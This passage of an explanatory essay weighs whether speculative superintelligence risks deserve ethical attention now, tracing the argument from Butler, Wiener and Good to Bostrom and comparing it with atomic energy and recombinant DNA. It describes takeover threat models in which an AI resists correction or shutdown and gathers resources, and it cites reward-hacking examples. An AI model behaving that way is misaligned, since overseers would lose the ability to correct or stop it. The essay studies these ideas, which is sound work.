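# Do speculative risks from superintelligence merit ethical attention now?

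## What is the dispute about, and what would count as attention?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human performance in nearly all intellectual fields. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have feared that people would lose control of such a system and that humanity might not survive. Others hope it will free people from ageing and the limits of the human mind. Philosophers disagree about whether either prospect deserves ethical attention today, when AI already causes more ordinary harms.

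In *AI Ethics* (2020), an introduction for general readers, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gave one early chapter to superintelligence and the "AI apocalypse" before moving on to privacy, responsibility and bias. Filippo Santoni de Sio (2021), reviewing the book for *Science and Engineering Ethics*, singled out its discussion of superintelligence for praise. He read Coeckelbergh as showing that fears of AI outsmarting humanity, and the related hope that people will go beyond their own limits, are "ethically irrelevant for now" and not very original as philosophy.

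Three claims carry this position, and they need quite different support.

One ground is that general AI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, is not close. Edgar Lyra (2024), one of the book's Brazilian translators, reports in his review, *Ética na inteligência artificial*, that Coeckelbergh stressed how little agreement there is on whether general AI is feasible and how far off it is. The words "for now" matter because this ground is a forecast, and forecasts go out of date. It would no longer hold if general AI seemed close. By early 2026, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treated it as an open question whether AI is on course for general intelligence.

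Another claim is that the fears are old. Santoni de Sio mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who raised similar concerns in the 1950s, and the older stories of the Golem and Frankenstein, in which a creation escapes its maker, and the Epic of Gilgamesh, with its dream of immortality. Coeckelbergh (2026) continues this line of work in *Artificial Religion*, which traces thinking about machines back to Western religious narratives. This history may well explain why the fear grips people, and it gives some reason to suspect that the shape of the story is what persuades them. But it doesn't bear on whether the fear is correct, since people were right to fear epidemics long before anyone understood them.

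Another claim is that present problems are more urgent. In *AI Ethics for Real Scenarios Leave Sci Fi for the Movies*, a Social Trends Institute interview about his book *AI Ethics*, Coeckelbergh complained of "far-future scenarios that distract from present and urgent ethical issues" and named surveillance, privacy, accountability and bias. This ranking could hold even if general AI were fairly near. But Santoni de Sio notes that the book's last chapter raises the question of whether AI ethics as a whole deserves so much effort while war, poverty, lack of water and climate change go unsolved. Anyone who ranks problems by urgency alone may therefore have to drop the work on biased algorithms too.

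Coeckelbergh's view is milder than the phrase "ethically irrelevant" suggests. In the same interview he allowed that science fiction can be a great starting point for philosophers. Lyra reproduces a five-point programme from the book, which begins with using philosophy and science to examine the assumptions behind the scenarios, including whether general AI is possible. So he objects mainly to how much of the debate superintelligence takes up. The philosopher Luciano Floridi is blunter. In *Ultraintelligent Machines* he tells readers to "stop worrying about distracting sci-fi scenarios" and turn to AI's real challenges.

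When Elisa Hulstaert (2026), in *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, asked Coeckelbergh why so few people seem worried about AI, he answered that the greatest risks stay abstract at first, as climate change did while it was a matter of models and predictions. He was talking about threats to democracy, which he thinks are approaching faster than people realise, but a defender of early work on superintelligence would reason the same way.

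### The terms, and what the fear shares with the hope

The definition of "general AI" above is based on performance. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021), Karina Vold and Daniel Harris instead define general intelligence by how a system works, as the ability to apply the same core set of cognitive resources to a wide range of tasks. Lyra gives the example of a general AI that could beat the chess champion, put the pieces back in the box, give the press interviews and manage the resulting schedule. Two people can watch the same system and disagree about whether it is general AI because one considers how many tasks it performs and the other considers how it performs them.

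Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book of that name, far exceeds this level in virtually every domain. Neither term implies consciousness. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, Rufin VanRullen (2025) attributes the belief that consciousness would make an AI a threat to humanity's survival to a common confusion between consciousness and intelligence. Vold and Harris complain that Hollywood has misrepresented the scholarly concern by focusing on conscious machines that decide to destroy people.

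An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For Bostrom, an existential catastrophe differs from others in scope and severity because it affects nearly all future generations and either kills them or leaves them permanently much worse off. Even a very large disaster may not meet this standard. Vold and Harris point out that nuclear war could kill on an unprecedented scale, but experts give it a relatively low probability of causing extinction.

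Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of body, mind and lifespan. Coeckelbergh treats it together with the fear of machines, with good reason, since both assume that minds can exceed human abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes optimists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as accepting that AI will surpass people and expecting things to go well. Pessimists such as Bostrom accept the same premise but expect grave danger. Some stories link the hope and the fear more closely. An essay from the Social Science Research Council observes that in popular AI narratives upheaval is a necessary step towards paradise, as in Jewish and Christian accounts of the end times.

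A sceptic who thinks machines will stay below the human level for the foreseeable future can set aside both the fear of superintelligence and much of the hope for it. But someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing can't dismiss the danger as science fiction. They also need to argue that people will stay in control.

### The argument for danger

Vold and Harris remark that writers on this subject rarely set out the argument explicitly. They offer a version in numbered premises, and Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give a longer survey of its parts. Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

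1. People can build general AI. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so nothing in principle stops engineers from producing it as well.
2. General AI leads quickly to superintelligence. Designing AI is itself an intellectual task, so a system that outdoes people at it can design a better designer, which can design a better one still. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper.
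3. Intelligence does not settle goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal.
4. Many different final goals call for the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and becoming more capable. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system that wanted only to prove theorems would still have a use for money, since money buys computers and research assistants.
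5. A superintelligent system with such aims may resist correction and shutdown, and people may be unable to stop it. If its goals conflict with human interests, the outcome could be an existential catastrophe.

The obvious reply to the last step is that people write the software and can give it harmless goals. Bales and colleagues answer with two small cases from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from a reward signal without being told how to do the task. In one, designers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of winning the race. The designers had chosen the wrong reward. In the other, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped, and kept doing so in places that had no monsters. The reward may have been fine, but the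 habit didn't suit the new surroundings. Neither program threatened anyone, but they show that a system can behave in ways its designers didn't want, and that the problem can stay hidden until the system is in use.

Vold and Harris derive only that it is *possible* to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. The five steps as they stand do not establish how likely that threat is. Similarly, the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence does not rule out bad goals, which leaves open how often the two will occur together. Bales and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objected that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have, and that these will reflect human intentions and training methods. Bales and colleagues think the argument would improve if its defenders said more about which goals those are.

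The argument is also stronger than it looks, because some of its parts are optional. Bales and colleagues describe two routes to dangerous power that don't require superintelligence: huge numbers of cheap copies working together, and people voluntarily handing over control, as an army might with its drones. Self-improvement doesn't require general AI either. Chalmers's reasoning applies to any ability that can be used to improve itself, and skill at designing and training AI systems could be one. Vold and Harris likewise think a narrow system might set off an intelligence explosion if it were good enough in the relevant fields and could act in the world. They mention AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved by playing against itself, but add that it could not do this. To answer the argument fully, a critic therefore has to show both that general AI is not close and that no narrower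 system could do the damage.

### Does self-improvement take off?

The premise most open to challenge is rapid self-improvement. Chalmers describes it as a progression from human-level AI to "AI+", which surpasses most people, and then to "AI++", which is far above the human level. He bases the step from AI+ to AI++ on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Bales and colleagues express it as C(t) = a × I(t), where I(t) is the intelligence available at time t, C(t) is the capacity to design intelligent systems, and a is a positive constant.

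The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers never gives enough reason to believe this. Thorstad also expects, on empirical grounds, that the fast growth of recent years will level off. If each generation of systems is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability grows more than a hundredfold over fifty generations. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never passes about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. Machines could therefore keep improving machines without producing an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Vold and Harris quote, has speculated that all intelligence may meet a "wall-of-complexity" of roughly this sort, which might partly explain why animals with bigger brains than ours aren't cleverer than we are.

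Bales and colleagues sympathise with Thorstad's call for more evidence, but they reply that the thesis is less outlandish than it first appears. The link between intelligence and design capacity can be indirect, since a better system might give human engineers good ideas for the next one. Each improvement can take years of trial and error, and the link need only hold for enough rounds to reach AI++.

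On this reply, intelligence still climbs, but more slowly. If years pass between one generation and the next, people have time to notice trouble and respond, and "explosion" is no longer the right word. Bales and colleagues conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case. They also raise a problem for both sides. The proportionality thesis, which says that capacity grows in proportion to intelligence, assumes that an amount of intelligence can be multiplied by a number. Perhaps people can only rank minds, saying that one is more intelligent than another but never that it is 1.4 times as intelligent. In that case nobody can even formulate the thesis, and the rival claim of diminishing returns would also be in trouble, since it too assumes that gains have sizes.

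Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon attack a different premise, that goals are independent of intelligence. They accept this when intelligence means skill at finding means to an end. But they argue that a system that threatened humanity would need a richer intelligence that included the ability to reflect on its own goals. Such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence, and might well abandon an absurd or cruel aim. Bales and colleagues reply that people with general intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Their objection is fair. It doesn't show that machines would resemble those people, but it does mean that anyone who expects intelligence to bring good sense with it has to argue for that.

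### Five kinds of attention

Attending to a risk can mean anything from writing a paper about it to outlawing the work that creates it. It helps to distinguish five kinds of attention, listed roughly from the one that needs the least justification to the one that needs the most: philosophical study, technical research, monitoring, regulation, and halting development.

Philosophical study means examining whether the argument above is sound and what its terms mean. This requires only some salaries and journal space, so the standard for justifying it can be low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even philosophers with compelling reasons to reject the argument should admit that they might be wrong, so discussion can be worthwhile at a very low probability of catastrophe. That standard alone is too generous, since nearly any odd hypothesis would meet it. Superintelligence has a stronger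 case because the stakes are large and people can examine the argument's premises one by one. The encyclopedia also cites Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who contend that those who dismiss the danger rely on "survival stories" just as speculative as the stories of destruction. If they are right, dismissing the danger responsibly also takes some study.

Technical research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their designers intend. It needs more money, people with rarer skills, and a problem that researchers can study in existing systems, such as the boat that went in circles. This research can be useful even if superintelligence never comes, so it is easier to defend than it would be if superintelligence were the only reason for it.

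Monitoring requires other people's cooperation. Someone must decide which abilities and incidents would count as warning signs, and companies must let outsiders look. If nobody knows how near general AI is, that uncertainty is itself a reason to keep measuring.

Regulation binds even people who reject the argument for it, so a legislator should give them more than the possibility of disaster. She needs some idea of how likely the disaster is, and some reason to think the rule will reduce the danger enough to justify the burden. Both are harder to provide when the evidence is theoretical. Vold and Harris explain that existential catastrophes are unprecedented, so arguments about them have to be theoretical, and claims about when or how they might happen are hard to check empirically or assess with standard risk analysis.

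Halting development is the most demanding response. If the fear is baseless, a halt deprives everyone of the technology's benefits, including people who had no say. Bales and colleagues point to the strong military and commercial incentives to continue, and expect that attempts to prevent development would be local and temporary without a global body able to enforce a permanent moratorium. A halt in one country might only move the work to another. The case for a halt therefore requires evidence about the danger, its timing, and what rivals would do, and the five-step argument provides no evidence about the last two.

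The order is only rough, since a short pause on one reckless project may be less burdensome than decades of heavy licensing. The facts alone also don't settle how much evidence is enough. Bales and colleagues report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent, while Thorstad doubts that the risk is significant. Someone who shares Carlsmith's estimate could find strong regulation, perhaps even a halt, well supported, and someone who shares Thorstad's doubts could still think the subject worth discussing in a seminar.

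Both camps make mistakes by confusing the five kinds. One moves from "this danger merits study" to "this technology must stop", while the other concludes that the study is pointless because the case for stopping is weak.

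## How were earlier forecasts of machines surpassing people received?

In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, is an early expression of the fear of superintelligence. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that had followed the vegetable and animal kingdoms. He traced its descent from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern and remarked that machines were developing far faster than animals. He concluded that people were building their own successors, because they were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which he thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity.

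Butler gave no date, but called the outcome "simply a question of time". He expected machines to keep people as people keep dogs and horses, and to treat them kindly because they would need humans to build, feed and repair them. He admitted that this protection would weaken if machines learned to reproduce. Yet he also called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, our servitude had begun. It's hard to tell how much of this he meant, since he also imagined two steam engines mating and producing offspring. As Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Butler reused the piece in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Darwin took offence.

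Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, returned to Butler's idea in 1951 in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme called *The '51 Society*. He argued that a machine able to learn from experience could come to think much as people do. He said such machines would soon surpass us, because they would not die and could sharpen one another's wits. He expected them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, but he too set no date. A panel discussed each talk afterwards, and its regular members included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

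John von Neumann, whom Santoni de Sio names as an earlier source of the fear, is a weaker example than he seems. His best-known remark comes from *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The conversation, as Ulam reports it, concerned technology in general, and he does not mention intelligent machines or any danger from them. Ulam also writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but that afterwards he thought another calamity extremely likely almost at once, and it didn't come.

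### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, made the first detailed argument for danger in this series of forecasts. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people had "pooh-poohed" the danger and flatly contradicted Butler. They assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and concluded that machines must always stay under human control. Wiener thought they were judging new machines by those of Butler's day, which had only power, whereas the machines of 1960 had some capacity for thought and communication.

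His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). It reviewed past games, changed the weight it gave to features of the position, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued from such cases that a learning machine reaches its decisions by stages its designer no longer follows. It also works faster than people do, so they may understand what it did only after it has finished. An off switch is then little help, because nobody knows in time that they should use it. He concluded that everything depends on giving the machine the right purpose at the start.

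Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory that an owner programs for maximum output, and which bankrupts him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. He also imagined a machine that trains on war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Neither example requires a machine more intelligent than people or a date for its arrival. Wiener declined to predict even when machines would play master-level chess, saying he was not enough of an expert, though friends of his expected it in 10 to 25 years.

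Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer supplied.

Samuel was right that machines have no will, but Wiener hadn't said they do. The genies and talismans in Wiener's article are dangerous because they grant exactly what someone asked for. Wiener feared just the kind of aim that a machine derives by rule from a badly stated purpose.

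Samuel had a better argument, which the journalist Gilbert Burck reported four years later in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). People can teach a machine to be intelligent only if they understand intelligence better than the machine does, so human understanding, and with it human control, must improve as machines do. Samuel concluded that man, as the originator, will "necessarily be on top". If true, this would answer Wiener, but Samuel's own program was awkward evidence for it because by then the program regularly beat Samuel. He explained that it had no knowledge that a person couldn't have, and that it won by doing in seconds a detailed analysis that would take a person years. His account is fair, but in giving it he conceded the difference in speed that worried Wiener.

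Samuel returned to the subject long after Wiener's death, writing in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears had turned out largely unjustified. But in the 1952 paper Samuel was commenting on, Wiener had seen little to fear, partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited. Samuel said Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible on this point. Anyone who discounts Wiener's warnings because of his record therefore has the same reason to discount his reassurances.

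### Good and Vinge put dates on it

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made a much bolder forecast in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a small further increase in cost would reach "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before.

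Good's guess, "for what it is worth", was that machines would surpass people in 1978. He said he might be wrong and machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, machines would still transform information retrieval, translate languages, and write music and poetry, though most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling.

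Good supported building ultraintelligent machines, though in 1962 he worried that rival machines might come into conflict and proposed a single one under United Nations control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the source of the "intelligence explosion" idea that Chalmers later developed, he went further and wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to a book excerpt on Bookmate, he also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* leaves out that condition.

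Good recalled that most scientists denied thinking machines were feasible when Turing wrote about them in 1950. Good's own 1965 argument eventually became well known, and according to Gizmodo, discussions of the subject rarely leave it out.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, linked the idea of an intelligence explosion to its dangers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He asked whether people could avoid this or, if not, guide events so that they would survive. As evidence, he cited the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware over the previous few decades. He thought that improving human brains could also lead to superhuman intelligence.

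In March 1993, Vinge predicted that machines would surpass people within thirty years. A correspondent had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he set firmer limits, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023 without a machine that surpassed people across the board, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

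### The promised successes, and the disappointment

The predictions that did most to discredit AI came from researchers who promised success. In 1957 Herbert Simon, of what is now Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important new theorem and write music of aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of programs. He had early evidence in a program he wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, which proved theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, in one case more briefly than the book did. Simon still stood by the forecast when Burck wrote about him in 1964. Newell and Simon also predicted a program that would do practically everything a human brain can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within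 thirty years. He said a reasonable conversation with a machine might take ten years to achieve, or five with hard work, but would never happen if researchers loafed.

Burck was sceptical of the researchers, but he didn't much like the warnings either. He opened with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, and treated the fear of computers as the latest form of an ancient anxiety. When David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned in *Science* that people would hand moral and military decisions to machines, he replied that their case came from "supposition and extrapolation" rather than experience. He still allowed that only fools would not pause over it. The psychologist Ulric Neisser gave him a different reason for concern. Neisser was uneasy about machines with narrow motives making social and military decisions, though he thought people would have no more cause to fear machines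 that really thought like humans than to fear humans.

Meanwhile, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had studied the field for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. He found that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded early and then stagnated. He thought the problem was more fundamental than slow progress. A chess player, for example, senses where on the board something interesting is happening before working through any moves, while a program has to search through possibilities by rule. He concluded that some of what people do would require an entirely different kind of computer. Dreyfus expanded the case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. Santoni de Sio notes that the philosopher John Searle later used similar arguments, and that some AI researchers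 did too, under the name of embodied and situated cognition.

At the time, AI researchers were furious. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, whose headings include "The Funniest Example" and "Penetration or Muddle?". The dispute was also about honesty, and one chapter, "Liars?", discusses whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties or implied that his prediction had almost come true.

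In 1973, the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's research. He judged that the field had fallen well short of its promises. He mainly blamed "combinatorial explosion", the way that possibilities multiply as a problem grows, so that a method that works on a toy example fails on a real one. Burck put the number of choices in a game of checkers at 10<sup>40</sup>, which the fastest computer of 1964 could not have worked through in the age of the universe. After Lighthill's report, support for AI dwindled at most British universities. American military funders also became less willing to pay for open-ended research, and people later called the period an "AI winter".

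The cycle then repeated. American Heritage recounts that companies tried many industrial applications in the 1980s, most of which failed, and that in 1989 the Pentagon gave up on a "smart truck" meant to drive itself around a battlefield. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. By then most people thought his defeat showed only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation.

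### What a missed date refutes

Much of this history mixes the claim that machines will surpass people by a certain year with the claim that it would be dangerous if they did. People who made one claim often did not make the other.

| Forecaster | Date for machines surpassing people | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | None | Expected kind masters, yet urged people to destroy all machines |
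| Simon, 1957 | 1967, for chess and three other achievements | None in the forecast |
| Wiener, 1960 | None | Machines could act on a wrong purpose too fast for people to intervene |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | Machines might come into conflict with one another |
| Minsky, by 1964 | About 1994, "in many ways" | None in the forecast |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2023, or 2030 at the outside | The human era would end |

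The website SuperintelligenceRecord, in *I. J. Good*, lists Good's 1965 prediction that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. It correctly counts the prediction as wrong, because the century ended without one. Good's guess of 1978 was also wrong, but missing the date leaves open what such a machine would do. Similarly, suppose an engineer predicts that builders will finish a dam in 1970, and that it will flood the valley if it bursts. If they don't finish until 1990, she was wrong about the schedule, but nobody has learned anything from the delay about the strength of the wall.

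Forecasters who miss a date do lose some credibility, but how much depends on why they missed it. Nobody had built a machine with even a lizard's intelligence by 1978, the first step in Good's forecast, so his claim that the step from a baby to Newton would be easy was never tested. Still, he had misjudged how hard intelligence is to build, and his intelligence explosion depends on a similar judgement, that a clever machine could easily build a cleverer one. His failed date ought therefore to lower confidence in the explosion somewhat. It matters much less for Wiener, who gave no date and whose argument didn't need an explosion.

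Dreyfus and Lighthill criticised what AI could do and what researchers had promised. Neither showed that a machine that surpassed people would be safe, but their criticism supported Coeckelbergh's practical conclusion "for now". A sceptic in 1962 would have been right to advise against rearranging public priorities on the forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 1978, even if Good was right about everything but the year.

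### Is an old fear a worse one?

Critics have called these fears unoriginal since at least 1964, when Burck made much the same comparison with Frankenstein. The complaint still appears in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, which presents Wiener as the forerunner of today's worriers. It is only partly true, because the conclusion is old but several of the arguments for it were new when they were made. Butler argued by analogy with evolution, Wiener from speed and badly stated purposes, and Good from machines that design machines, which neither the Golem nor Frankenstein's monster does.

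A fear's age can count against it if the feared event had a chance to happen during those years. Suppose a pessimist holds that since 1960 there has been a 1 per cent chance each year of machines overpowering humanity, while a sceptic holds that there has been none. The pessimist should have given humanity a probability of 0.99<sup>66</sup>, or roughly one half, of reaching 2026 without being overpowered, while the sceptic should have given it a probability of 1. The fact that machines have not overpowered humanity therefore favours the sceptic by about two to one, which is real but not overwhelming evidence.

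Most of the people in this history weren't pessimists of that sort. Turing and Vinge expected trouble only after machines had surpassed people. Like the sceptic, they would have expected the years before that to pass quietly, so the record doesn't favour either side. The years from 1863 to the first electronic computers provide almost no evidence on anyone's view. The record is stronger evidence against Wiener, because he thought that fast machines could do great harm without being cleverer than people. Samuel was therefore entitled to cite three decades of fairly harmless automation against him.

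If old legends help to explain why people fear thinking machines, then the popularity of that fear is poor evidence of how dangerous the machines are. The appeal of a comforting story is equally poor evidence of safety. Samuel's view that man, as the originator, must remain above the machine flatters people at least as much as Frankenstein frightens them, though this doesn't make it false.

Wiener knowingly used fables. He told the story of the Monkey's Paw, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death, and he later called a book *God and Golem, Inc.* But he also explained that both the fables and automation involve an agent that acts quickly, can't easily be stopped, and has an incomplete account of what people want. A critic can check whether a real machine has each of these features. The boat-racing program that circled for points, for example,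 had an incomplete account of what people wanted. Samuel instead focused on the genie and spent much of his reply denying that machines have a will.

The fear's long history does not count in its favour either, because the half a dozen eminent people who shared it had mostly read one another rather than reaching the same conclusion independently. Turing and Wiener both referred to Butler, and Vinge quoted Good.

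## What happened to speculative fears about other technologies?

People feared some other technologies before anyone had built them, or before they had done any visible harm, and it is now mostly clear whether those fears came true. Nobody can yet know this about superintelligence. Advocates of early work can cite the atomic bomb, which a novelist described three decades before Hiroshima, while sceptics can cite the swarms of tiny self-copying machines that alarmed newspaper readers in the early 2000s and never appeared.

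### Atomic energy

H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) traced the idea to *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909) by the chemist Frederick Soddy. Physicists already knew that radium gives off a great deal of energy, but nobody knew how to make atoms release it on demand.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that talk of using atomic energy was moonshine. In the version that Badash (1986) quotes, he limited this claim to the means then available and "our present knowledge", and that limited claim was correct. But in his biographer's text of the speech, he also said that physicists were unlikely ever to get energy of commercial value from the atom, a forecast that proved wrong.

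Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in London. He had read Wells the year before and taken the book as fiction. Now it occurred to him that the atoms of some element might each release two neutrons when split by one. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. The two neutrons would split two more atoms, which would release four, and so on. After eighty doublings the number passes 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

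Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and had the British government keep the patent secret. He named no element that would work, and his worked example relied on a double neutron that nobody had observed. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money and found scientific secrecy alien. Szilard estimated that £2,000 would pay for a systematic test of the elements, but physicists showed no enthusiasm. This isn't clearly regrettable, since the discovery of a chain reaction in 1935 would have given German physicists four more years before the war to think about it.

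Chemists in Berlin found the missing piece at the end of 1938, when they discovered that neutrons split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi to keep further work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

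In the spring of 1939 Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but delay publication. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Fermi went along reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and it went on publishing. The French doubted that everyone would keep the pact and feared losing credit and funds. They also thought power stations were much nearer than weapons. Weart points out that they were right about the only bomb anyone had then considered, a mass of many tons of natural uranium.

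Physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940. By then they had more important findings to hide, including the discovery that reactors can make plutonium, so Szilard's precautions partly worked despite coming late. His fear also helped bring about the atomic bomb. In August 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one.

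### Setting fire to the air

While planning the atomic bomb in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, and that the fusion might release enough heat to spread. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the novelist Pearl Buck quoted the physicist Arthur Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk this. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical work, dismissed Teller's idea at once.

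A calculation could settle the matter, because such a fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses. The main loss is radiation from fast electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates over a range of temperatures. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming, in effect, that nuclei react whenever they touch. Losses still exceeded gains, by a factor of about 1.6 at the narrowest point, just above 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

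Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) dates the report on atmospheric ignition to about six months before the first nuclear test in July 1945. But the Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates it to April 1946, nine months after the test. The physicists must therefore have relied on earlier versions of the argument when they went ahead with the test. In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe said that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". The report is more cautious, calling the argument complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory, and recommending further work.

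The fear was false, but it was still worth investigating. The investigation took a few physicists a little time, and no one could have known the answer without it.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and he postponed the experiment.

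In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk with little data. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded rules. The more dangerous an experiment might be, the better sealed the laboratory had to be, and researchers were to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside it. They kept some experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

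Some eminent biologists thought the alarm was excessive. James Watson signed the letter but soon regretted it, and Joshua Lederberg warned that provisional guidelines would become law. Later evidence mostly supported them. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments were exempt.

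Recombinant DNA research caused no known epidemic, either under the strict rules or after they were relaxed. A large danger would have shown up as the rules loosened and experiments multiplied, so the original fears about ordinary laboratory work were probably greatly exaggerated. The Asilomar conference is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

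### The ozone layer

Ozone loss differs from the other cases because the technology was already in every kitchen. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays, and manufacturers valued them because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland pointed out what followed from this. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

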